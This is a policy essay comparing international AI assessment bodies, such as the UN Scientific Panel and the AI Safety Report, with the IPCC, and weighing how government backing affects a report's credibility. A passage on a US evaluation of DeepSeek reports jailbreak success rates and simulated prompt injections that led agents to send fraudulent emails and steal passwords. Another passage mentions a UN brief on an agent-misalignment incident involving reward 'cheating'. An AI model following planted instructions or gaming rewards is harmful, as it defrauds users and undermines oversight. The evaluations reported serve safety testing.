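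Governments could delay the IPCC's work without changing any findings because its rules have them decide the work plan by consensus. An AI body could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval but leave out that rule, and so avoid the worst of the delay. The UN General Assembly in effect did the opposite of the IPCC by requiring a yearly report in the UN Panel's founding resolution. Governments therefore settled the timetable once, before the reports contained anything for them to fear.

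### Two-thirds instead of everyone

Governments can have a say over the text without having to reach consensus. In April 2025, during the UN talks, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a voting council of 40 member states. Experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent on its own.

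An amendment needs a two-thirds majority, which is 27 of the council's 40 votes. Under consensus, the coal-subsidy delegation described earlier could hold up the sentence alone. On this council it would need 26 allies to amend the sentence, and any 14 governments that trusted the experts could stop it by withholding their votes.

These figures assume that abstaining counts as a refusal. If the council followed the General Assembly's practice and counted only members who vote, ten abstentions would leave 30 votes. Then 20 votes would be enough to change the text, and 11 would be enough to block a change. A state that abstained to stay out of a quarrel between larger powers would therefore make the experts' text slightly easier to overturn.

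Much also depends on who sits on the council. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each region, opening the rest to general election and making it customary to include the leading AI countries. If the council instead mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite a sentence. A bloc that large would seldom vote together on the wording of a finding about AI, but its share of the seats may help explain why rich countries opposed any such channel.

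The scheme is weakest at the end, when the council must approve the report as a whole, again by two-thirds if it can't reach consensus. Fourteen states can therefore block either an amendment or the entire report. A group too small to pass an amendment could threaten to vote the report down unless the experts softened the passage it objected to. The proposal includes no procedure for what happens if the report is rejected. One fix would be to publish the report anyway on a fixed date, with whatever amendments had passed by then.

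Morse and colleagues deliberately accept some political influence because they expect states to publicise and use a report that they have approved. They limit the delay by letting expert working groups publish preliminary reports twice a year without a government vote. As precedents for the council, they cite the governing bodies of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which have 35 and 36 member states. These are encouraging examples of small councils handling technical subjects, but the decisions cited are about safety standards, budgets and the choice of experts, not whether a description of disputed evidence is accurate. The final UN resolution did not include a council, so the idea remains untested for AI.

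### Consensus among scientists alone

Bommasani's proposal, by contrast, leaves governments out. Bommasani divides the work behind good policy into producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it, and concludes that nobody is doing the last of these for AI. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, do this.

A synthesis might record that one group of economists expects AI to raise productivity a great deal and another does not. A consensus process would bring the two groups together repeatedly until they agreed on something, even if only on which data would prove one of them wrong. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and wants it to remain one. Producing the report already takes more than a hundred people many months, and it could simply include whatever agreement the conference reached.

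The case for NeurIPS is that scientists already go there. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani thinks the government summits on AI change too much with politics. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The paper predates the UN Panel and sets it aside in a footnote, because the panel's function was still unclear and its future in doubt.

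Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that they don't need to agree on everything. That seems right, and the IPCC's calibrated vocabulary shows how to publish partial agreement. NeurIPS's financial ties to industry are a harder problem. Companies employ many of its attendees, have representatives among its leaders and pay for much of the conference. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But organisers can give a paper to another reviewer when one has a conflict. If the conference depends on AI developers for its funding, changing reviewers would not remove its own conflict when it assesses whether a new rule for those developers would work.

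The paper's definition of a "legitimate" process also has a gap. It covers whether the process reflects expertise and whether scientists can easily join, but Cash and colleagues also included respect for the people a report affects. A regulator in Nairobi would have no more part in a NeurIPS consensus than in a report by five wealthy countries, and might give it no more weight. The conference could plausibly supply better-agreed science than the UN can, but it has no means of making a government feel bound by it.

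### How fast is fast enough?

IPCC cycles last six to seven years, as Oweke notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article. Nobody proposes that for AI, and a rough calculation shows why. The UN Panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, the tasks become about 3.3 times as long in a year (2 to the power 12/7), and at the faster rate, 8 times. Over six years, even the slower rate would make them more than a thousand times as long. The trend may not last six years, and it covers only one kind of task, but even a yearly report on this subject is badly out of date by the time the next one appears.

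The AI reports have answered with shorter cycles, and with shorter documents in between. What they give up is mostly review.

| Document | Time taken | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Several rounds by experts and governments, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
| Safety Report, full edition | About a year | Outside specialists, the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society |
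| Safety Report, Key Updates | Two in the autumn of 2025, between yearly editions | The 2024 rules covered only the first report and so set no review for updates |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | About three months | Discussion among the 40 members; the Panel's account mentions no outside review |
| UN Panel, brief of September 2026 | Released within twelve weeks of the incident it covers | Less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and published before editing |

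The Safety Report's yearly edition is less hurried than it looks. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, which left about half a year to write and circulate drafts. The Key Updates save time by covering less, so the writers did not have to reopen every chapter. But an adviser who wanted up-to-date findings in December 2025 had to read the January edition and two updates, and work out which of the January findings the updates had superseded.

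The sources used in fast reports have also had less checking. Bommasani notes that the Safety Report's writers judge work without peer review by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. If they misjudge a preprint, the reviewers of the draft may be the first outsiders to catch the problem, whereas a journal paper cited by the IPCC has at least been through peer review already. A report built on new work therefore needs more review of its own text than a slow one does, but has less time for it.

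### The preliminary report

The UN Panel's members had to produce their first report before most of them had worked together, and it shows some signs of haste. Its list of 386 references includes the same OECD volume three times and the 2026 Safety Report twice. Correcting these duplicates would not change any finding. More importantly, the Panel's main conclusion on governance, about the dilemma of acting before the evidence is in, cites the Safety Report directly. Borrowing from an existing assessment is a sensible way to save months, but a mistake in that assessment may be repeated in the new one.

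The members acknowledge much of what they could not do in the time available. They list seven areas where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects of AI on jobs and whether existing governance measures work. More review would not have filled most of these gaps, because the underlying research does not exist. Outside consultation is still to come, so part of the review will take place after publication.

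Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the Secretariat, was less careful in the United Nations release, where he described the realities set out in the report as "independently verified". The Panel's members are independent of governments, and they drew on published research. But verification normally means that someone other than the authors has checked the work, and the Panel mentions no such check in its account of its process.

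### Advice within weeks

The UN Panel's brief of 21 September 2026 on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is the fastest product of either series. The incident took place between May and July, so there had been no time for a scientific literature on it to develop. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and earlier research on similar behaviour.

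The brief includes some precautions that suit a text of this kind. It separates what has happened from what might happen with more capable systems, and gives no probability for the worst outcomes. It presents approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. The Panel has promised to post revised versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so that readers can see what has changed.

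The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used bolder language in its press notice than in its brief, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A delegate short of time probably read the notice and left the brief for later, which is a reason to review the notice at least as carefully as the brief.

About two weeks after the brief appeared, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected to its choice of case, its language and its remedies. The brief says at the outset that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and imply no humanlike mind, but later says that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues are right that the second passage fits poorly with the first. This problem, at least, came from producing the brief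 quickly, since an outside reviewer would very likely have marked the passage.

Their larger complaint is that the members treated a company's misconduct as a technical question about its models and passed too quickly over legal liability. Haste is a weaker explanation here. The brief does discuss liability, and gives reasons why courts might find it hard to apply: it can be difficult to show what caused a loss, what counts as reasonable care, and who could pay for damage too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues think liability is already sufficient grounds for action. With a lawyer among the reviewers, the brief might have covered liability at greater length, but two careful people can still disagree about whether to look to the model or the company to explain the same incident. A longer process would have brought this disagreement out before publication but would not have resolved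 it.

A long review doesn't catch everything either. The IPCC's 2007 report passed through every stage of the panel's procedure with a badly wrong date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers. The time review takes can also make a report less useful. Two weeks with outside readers would have meant either two weeks less for drafting or a release after the world leaders had left New York.

Some valuable parts of the IPCC's review take little time. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' answers, which would suit rapid briefs particularly well because the comments could come after publication. The Panel could invite objections for a month, answer them publicly and include the changes in the next version. Had it done this, Tucker and colleagues would have had a reply to argue with, and a government deciding how much weight to give the brief could have read both their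 objections and the reply.

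## Does government backing make a report more credible?

Readers who cannot check an AI report's evidence often judge it by who supports it. Surveys and experiments can test whether government support makes people more likely to believe a report. Whether that support also gives them a good reason to believe it depends on how the governments decide what to support. Government support may persuade readers when it gives them no good reason to believe the report, or make them distrust the report when it does.

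No published study appears to test how government backing affects trust in an AI report. The closest evidence is about science in general, and most of it concerns who pays for research or employs the researchers. These studies also look at ordinary citizens, whereas the AI reports are for ministers and officials, who may have their own experts.

### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Federal funding makes little overall difference to how much Americans say they trust research. In a January 2019 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Trust and Mistrust in Americans’ Views of Scientific Experts* (2019), 48% of US adults said that federal funding made no difference to whether they trusted a finding. Another 28% said they would trust the finding less, and 23% said more.

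The responses behind these averages differed by political affiliation. Among conservative Republicans, 41% trusted federally funded research less and 9% trusted it more, compared with 21% and 34% of liberal Democrats. Donald Trump was president at the time, so the conservatives' suspicion was probably not just dislike of the party in power.

Other features of a study had clearer effects on trust. Review by an independent committee raised trust for 52% of respondents and lowered it for 10%, and 57% trusted findings more if the researchers made their data public. Industry funding lowered trust for 58%. A sponsor who wants the American public to believe a report would therefore do better to publish the data and invite outside reviewers than to advertise the government's support.

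Experiments are useful here because people can misjudge what would sway them. In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) showed each of 1,005 US adults five pairs of imaginary scientists in March 2020 and asked which scientist in each pair should join a board advising local government. The researchers varied the scientists' sex, ethnicity, field and employer at random, so any consistent preference had to come from those features.

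Working for a university instead of the government raised a scientist's chance of selection by 9 percentage points. The scientist's field mattered more than the employer, as working in physics, medicine or environmental science instead of economics raised the chance by 16 to 31 points. The half of participants who also saw which party each scientist supported gave the employer less weight.

Only the Democrats in the experiment preferred university scientists to government ones, although in the Pew survey liberal Democrats were the group more favourable towards federal money. The most likely explanation is that Democrats think well of universities, so a university scientist with a federal grant benefits from both the post and the funding. Readers could see the Safety Report as either university or government work, because Bengio is a university professor but most of the Secretariat works for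 the British government.

A government sponsor looks more credible than a company. *Beware of vested interests* reports that in large surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia, people considered research less credible when a company had paid for it or carried it out. A company can reduce trust even when it is only one of several partners. In two experiments in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, adding the cereal maker Kellogg's to a research partnership made people see the partnership's procedures as less fair and its research as therefore less legitimate. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and scientific campaign group, had the opposite effect. The Safety Report's list of industry reviewers may therefore reduce trust in it somewhat, even though those reviewers know the models best.

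Suspicion about motives seems especially harmful to credibility. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that people thought less of a scientific claim after hearing that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not after hearing that the scientist was sloppy or poorly educated. However, the same paper cites a study in which a researcher's methods mattered much more than the source of funding. Still, someone who wanted to discredit a government-backed report would have some reason to attack the governments' motives rather than the science.

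All of this evidence comes from a few rich countries. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest survey, which asked 71,922 people the same questions between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), average trust in scientists was 3.62, and no country's average was low. People rated scientists highest on competence and lowest on openness, and only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views.

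Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that countries with more trusted governments also have more trusted scientists. One might expect that pattern if trust in a government extended to the scientists it supports. The correlation was 0.138, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.110 to 0.369, so a modest link is still possible. The comparison uses national averages, so it cannot show whether, within one country, people who distrust their government also distrust its scientists.

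Some countries with a reputation for corruption ranked much lower for trust in government than for trust in scientists, while the reverse tended to be true in less corrupt countries. An international report has to be believed in both kinds of country, and a ministry's name on its list of sponsors may reassure readers in some countries but make readers in others suspicious.

An experiment on AI reports themselves would not be hard to run. Researchers could give officials in several countries the same two-page summary, attribute it at random to the British government, the UN or a university, and ask how sound the findings seemed. Until then, the evidence suggests that government backing has a small effect on average and that the effect varies considerably between audiences.

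### When an endorsement is a reason to believe

Suppose a reader thinks that a finding is as likely to be sound as not. She knows from experience that a certain government endorses 90% of sound findings and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 100 findings like this one, 50 are sound and the government endorses 45 of them. The other 50 are unsound and it endorses 15. That makes 60 endorsed findings, of which 45 are sound, so once she hears of the endorsement she should be 75% confident. As a formula, this is Bayes' theorem:

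(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. A cautious government that endorsed 9% of sound findings and 3% of unsound ones would also raise her confidence to 75%. A government that endorsed 90% of both would leave it at 50%, where she started.

The government's silence is also evidence, provided she knows that it considered the finding. In the first case, it passed over 40 findings, of which only 5 were sound, so its silence should lower her confidence to 12.5%.

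The table adds two cases in which the government has a stake in the answer. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| The government's habits | Endorses if sound | Endorses if unsound | Confidence after endorsement | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges findings fairly well | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Endorses everything equally often | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Welcomes the finding | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
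| Would prefer the finding to be false | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

Nominating an adviser belongs in the second row. A government makes the nomination before the writers have settled the text, so its choice can't depend on whether a particular finding turns out to be sound. A competent adviser may still improve the report by catching mistakes in the draft. The reader might then reasonably start at 60% instead of 50%, but the adviser's work would be the reason, and an equally good reviewer from a university would justify the same increase.

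The last two rows describe a hypothetical country whose economy depends on AI companies. A report finds that their safeguards are easy to get round. The government has a motive to keep quiet even if this is true, and a much stronger one if it isn't, so it will endorse the finding only when the evidence is very hard to deny. An endorsement therefore raises the reader's confidence in the finding to 95%. If the report had found that the same companies' safeguards were the best in the world, the government would have been glad to agree whether or not it was true, so its agreement would be almost no evidence for the finding.

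How much credibility a government's backing adds to a report depends on the government's motives and on its ability to tell sound findings from unsound ones. A government with no AI specialists may be honest, but its backing may still add little. Britain is in a better position to judge because it has an institute that tests AI models.

The reader also can't judge a finding's credibility simply by counting the governments that endorse it. If two governments judged the finding independently at the first row's rates, their joint endorsement would raise her confidence in it to 90%, but if the second government just followed the first, her confidence should stay at 75%. The "over 30 countries and international organisations" behind the Safety Report therefore provide far fewer than thirty separate pieces of evidence for any one of its findings, and most of them only nominated somebody.

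### The US refusal to back the 2026 Safety Report

US officials commented on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report, but the United States declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. The department did not respond when asked why its position had changed.

The officials may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may have been withdrawing from international efforts of every kind, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. If American officials read the drafts and refused because they thought the evidence was poor, that is a reason to doubt the findings, especially as their government has access to unreleased models. If the administration would have refused any such report, its refusal belongs in the second row of the table and should not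 affect anyone's view of the findings.

The report's disclaimer makes the second explanation a little more likely, because it would have let a government that disputed a few findings stay on the list with little difficulty. The White House's later conduct also fits a general policy. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump called in September 2026 for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. Neither point is conclusive. Readers would have learned far more from an objection in a footnote, which the 2024 rules allowed government nominees to make, than from an unexplained refusal, because they could have checked the disputed finding.

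Bengio responded mildly that the more agreement there is around the world on understanding AI, the better. He is surely right about legitimacy, since the United States, home to most of the leading developers, is now missing from the list of nominators. But adding its name would have given readers hardly any new reason to believe the findings. The greater loss may be the chance of the United States endorsing specific findings. It is one of very few governments informed enough to do so, and endorsing a finding about American companies would usually be against its own interest.

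### The vote on the UN Panel's members

The US government did explain its objection to the UN Panel. On 12 February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the 40 members, and lost by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and was concerned that the selection had not been transparent. It preferred to work with "like-minded nations".

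The argument about authority is weak against the Panel, whose members may not recommend policy and can influence readers only by convincing them. It is stronger against the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Lovelace's delegation also condemned as overreach. According to the United Nations, the delegation wanted the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

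The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss. The Panel's 40 members include two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and one Russian. Two are American: Vipin Kumar, a data-mining researcher at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The three Chinese and Russian members can't push through a finding that the others reject. But they might be able to get one softened, and outsiders can't rule this out while the Panel has no published rule for settling disagreements. Publishing such a rule would do more to address the worry than replacing members.

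Parts of the US position remain unclear. The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, with the same mandate that the US delegation now called an overreach. Only the list of names was new, which suggests either that the selection was the problem or that Washington's general policy had hardened since then. The delegation also objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but did not say what change would have satisfied it.

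Uruguay's delegate, replying for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". The bloc shared the Americans' stated standard and said it had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection with regional and academic diversity, but it welcomed the list (Group of 77, 2026). Mexico's delegate praised the diligence of the selection and regretted a vote on the list as a whole. Neither delegate described how the UN had weighed candidates against each other, which was what the Americans had complained about.

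Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. It called on the members to uphold the scientific excellence and independence on which their legitimacy would rest, but did not directly address the US objections. Ukraine, which had abstained because of the Russian member, joined this statement. Britain's delegate also treated trust as something the members still had to earn, and said governments would not widely use the reports without that trust.

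Of the UN's 193 member states, 74 voted neither for nor against the list, including two that abstained. The vote was only on names, so it is not evidence about any finding, but it does bear on whether governments regard the process as fair. The most informative votes on that question came from America's allies in Europe and Asia, which supported the list even though they had a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Russia and China also voted for it, as was to be expected.

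### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments sometimes produce their own assessments and reach conclusions that suit them. On 30 September 2025, the US Department of Commerce published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. This was a product test rather than a scientific assessment, but readers had the same difficulty deciding how far to trust a government with a stake in the result.

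The evaluators worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how they compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

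DeepSeek's models did worse than the US models on almost every measure. The best US model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The testers also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading US models, and some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords in simulation.

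Other results were weaker than the headlines suggested. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a comparison with one model, which was 35% cheaper on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying shares for one DeepSeek model, V3.1, which repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. The difference is real, but "four times" gives little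 idea of how rarely an English-speaking user would encounter these claims.

The politics of CAISI's evaluation were plain from the start. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and on 1 August 2025 senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to press him about DeepSeek's security and its alleged help to China's military (U.S. Senate, 2025). Lutnick presented the published evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. Governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's, for which American models are also foreign, can't use those results to judge foreign AI in general.

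Supporters in Washington immediately used the evaluation. Axios reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. China's foreign ministry had already objected to such restrictions in March, when the Commerce Department reportedly barred its staff from using DeepSeek. According to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025), a spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology.

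The angriest reply came from Eric Hartford, who makes openly available models with the safeguards removed and so had a stake in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He complained that outsiders could not reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. He also thought it misleading to mix up DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, with a downloaded copy of the model, which sends no data.

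Some of this criticism is misplaced. Hartford repeatedly points out that there is no evidence of spyware in the models, but NIST did not allege any in its announcement. He faults CAISI for leaving out other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, can be downloaded just as DeepSeek's can. The private benchmarks also serve a legitimate purpose, because a developer can inflate a model's score by training it on public test questions.

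His point about bias is a good one. When NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it defined the political score as the average share of the party's talking points that a model agrees with. Such a test can only detect Chinese bias, so it can't show whether an American model repeats Washington's talking points just as readily. Kimi's score also varied greatly by language, from about 26% in Chinese to 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Cairo using the model in Arabic would therefore have much less to worry about than the headline suggests.

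Readers who distrusted CAISI's motives could find plenty of evidence about censorship from people with less at stake. Three months before the evaluation, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek answered most politically sensitive questions but left out relevant material, some of which had appeared in the model's intermediate reasoning. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the European research institute CEIAS, found party messaging in about a quarter of DeepSeek's answers on sensitive topics, including answers about other countries.

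A third audit, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek's R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed from the other models' in all ten categories, but those of a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Because the comparison models were mostly Western, the audit measures how far answers differ from Western models' answers, not how accurate they are. Still, it shows that the same model can behave differently depending on who runs it, so findings about one version of a DeepSeek model may not apply to another.

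CAISI's main political finding therefore holds up reasonably well, although its sponsor wanted it to be true. A government's interest in a conclusion is a reason to give its word less weight, as in the third row of the table, and to look for other evidence, but the conclusion can still be true.

CAISI's next major test of DeepSeek gave readers better reasons to trust it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, has no statement from the Commerce Secretary and does not mention adversaries. The evaluators had committed to their benchmarks in advance, so they could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. To check they were running the model properly, they first reproduced one of the company's published scores. They estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

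CAISI's evaluators also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than its closest American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. On individual benchmarks it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This was an unwelcome result for a body whose stated purpose includes advancing American leadership in AI, so it belongs in the last row of the table. It also makes the opposite finding from 2025 a little more believable, because it suggests that the evaluators report the costs they measure, whichever country's model is cheaper.

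It is less certain that they can go on doing so. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Political superiors could make the centre's work less trustworthy without altering any numbers, by holding back the next result that favours a Chinese company. Readers would then see only the politically welcome results. If the centre announced each test before running it, outsiders would at least notice when a result was not published.

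## To whom do the authors answer?

The authors answer to the governments that commissioned their reports, to other scientists, to the courts and to the public. All of these can ask for an explanation, but few can penalize the authors for a poor one. Governments have the strongest powers, and are also the group the authors most need to be independent of.

### The commissioning governments

The Safety Report's Chair answers mainly to the UK government, which commissioned him. But the government's 2024 rules assign nobody to judge his conduct and give no grounds for dismissing him or a writer. The government could withdraw its staff or decline to commission another edition. Either would be a poor penalty for, for example, one writer's undeclared consultancy, because it would also harm every other contributor and reader.

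The UN Panel's Co-Chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the first briefing, on 19 June 2026, the European Union asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Ressa replied that members keep their disclosures up to date, and that the Panel limits the role of its support staff and strictly controls who can attend meetings or see documents. Ressa added that when someone suspects undue influence, the members discuss it and are "very transparent about it among the panel".

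Britain's delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The Co-Chairs answered neither question at the meeting, though delegates could send questions in writing. The resolution gives a dissatisfied government no further step, such as a vote on whether the answers were good enough.

Governments might be able to act against an individual member. The members are "experts on mission", a status the UN gives to people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. The UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) make such experts accountable to the organisation for carrying out their functions properly. According to the official commentary, the Secretary-General or the appointing authority can admonish an expert or end the assignment.

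It is unclear how a member of the Panel could be removed. The Secretary-General recommended the members, but the General Assembly appointed them, and resolution 79/325 has no procedure for removing one. If a member hid a large shareholding in an AI company, the Secretary-General might be able to dismiss them, or he might have to ask 193 governments to vote. This uncertainty makes it harder to remove a dishonest member, but it also protects members who have annoyed a powerful government by doing their work honestly.

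### Donors

Governments that fund the Panel have a less visible form of influence. The resolution gave the Panel no new budget, at a time when the UN was short of cash. When a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation without money would support the Panel, he said there would be many possibilities of finding funds, according to the United Nations. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for contributions without which the Panel could not have done its work. In June, Bengio asked delegates to keep paying for meetings like the Panel's meeting in Madrid.

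A donor who dislikes one of the Panel's findings can give nothing the following year without explanation, whereas closing the Panel would take a public decision by the UN General Assembly. Public disclosure of contributions therefore matters. A draft from early June 2025 invited voluntary contributions without requiring disclosure, but the adopted resolution calls for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

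The Panel has named its donors, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found this inadequate because the Panel's report gives no amounts, does not separate money from help in kind and does not mention any conditions. They say this is not evidence that donors have captured the Panel. They propose pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular report or brief.

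Spain co-led the negotiations on the resolution with Costa Rica, hosted the Madrid meeting and appears on the donor list. It may have done all this simply out of enthusiasm for the project, and there is no public sign that it asked for anything in return. Readers could check this if the funding agreement were published, including the amount and any conditions.

Tucker and colleagues think it awkward for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power to depend on three rich countries and the Omidyar Network, a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up the network with his wife Pam. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, states below it that it has also received Omidyar grants. These evidently did not stop it from publishing criticism of another recipient. This is only one case, but it shows that readers cannot infer much about a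 donor's influence from a list of donors.

### What contributors must disclose

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose "all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, when nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment. The early June draft was weaker, but it expressly covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, a phrase the final text leaves out. The resolution also does not specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them or what happens to a member who leaves something out.

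In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report, and the Panel appears to have published none since. They compare the Panel with three other scientific bodies, which are in the table alongside the two AI reports.

| Body | What happens to individual declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search its database of members' forms |
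| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Declarations are confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
| UN Panel | Members must make them, but the resolution does not require publication or name a reviewer |
| Safety Report | The 2024 rules promise openness about contributors' interests, without specifying a form |

Some good candidates would refuse to serve if they had to publish their savings or their spouse's employer, and an author from an authoritarian country might face worse than embarrassment. The IPCC's arrangement protects privacy while still making someone responsible for reading the forms. For accountability, the committee probably matters more than publication, because it can ask questions and require a change. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to have both a committee and publication, along with rules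 on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

The Safety Report's rules require it to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs" and to publish the contributors' names. The 2026 edition also lists affiliations, so readers can see when a reviewer works for Anthropic or Microsoft. An affiliation does not show whether a professor owns shares in an AI company, advises one or runs a laboratory with grants from one. The rules do not specify whether contributors must declare these interests, and they make nobody responsible for checking.

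Bengio's positions show why naming an author's employer is not enough to identify their interests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes him as a professor, the founder of Mila and Co-President of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Mila also supplies some of the Safety Report's staff. None of this is secret or improper. But an organisation that works on AI safety stands to gain when a report concludes that the subject needs more attention, even if the conclusion is correct. The resolution's phrase "professional interests" seems broad enough to cover this kind of interest.

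### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that four of the UN Panel's 40 members hold their main post at a large US technology company. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, both named in Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). He questions whether the Panel can resist the industry's influence, and adds that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended a central committee of experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government".

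The argument for including people from AI companies is that they know things nobody else does, such as how the companies trained their models, which safeguards failed in testing and what their unreleased systems can do. Without them, a panel might describe last year's models as the state of the art. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* warns of the risks when the people who make the rules have no connection to those who control the technology.

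However, company employees may bring less of this knowledge as members than one would hope. An employee usually can't share her company's secrets with 39 outsiders. She can tell them that a sentence about its models is wrong, but perhaps not why, and they must then take her word on the subject where her employer has the most at stake. Companies can also contribute without being authors, as they already do by commenting on drafts of the Safety Report.

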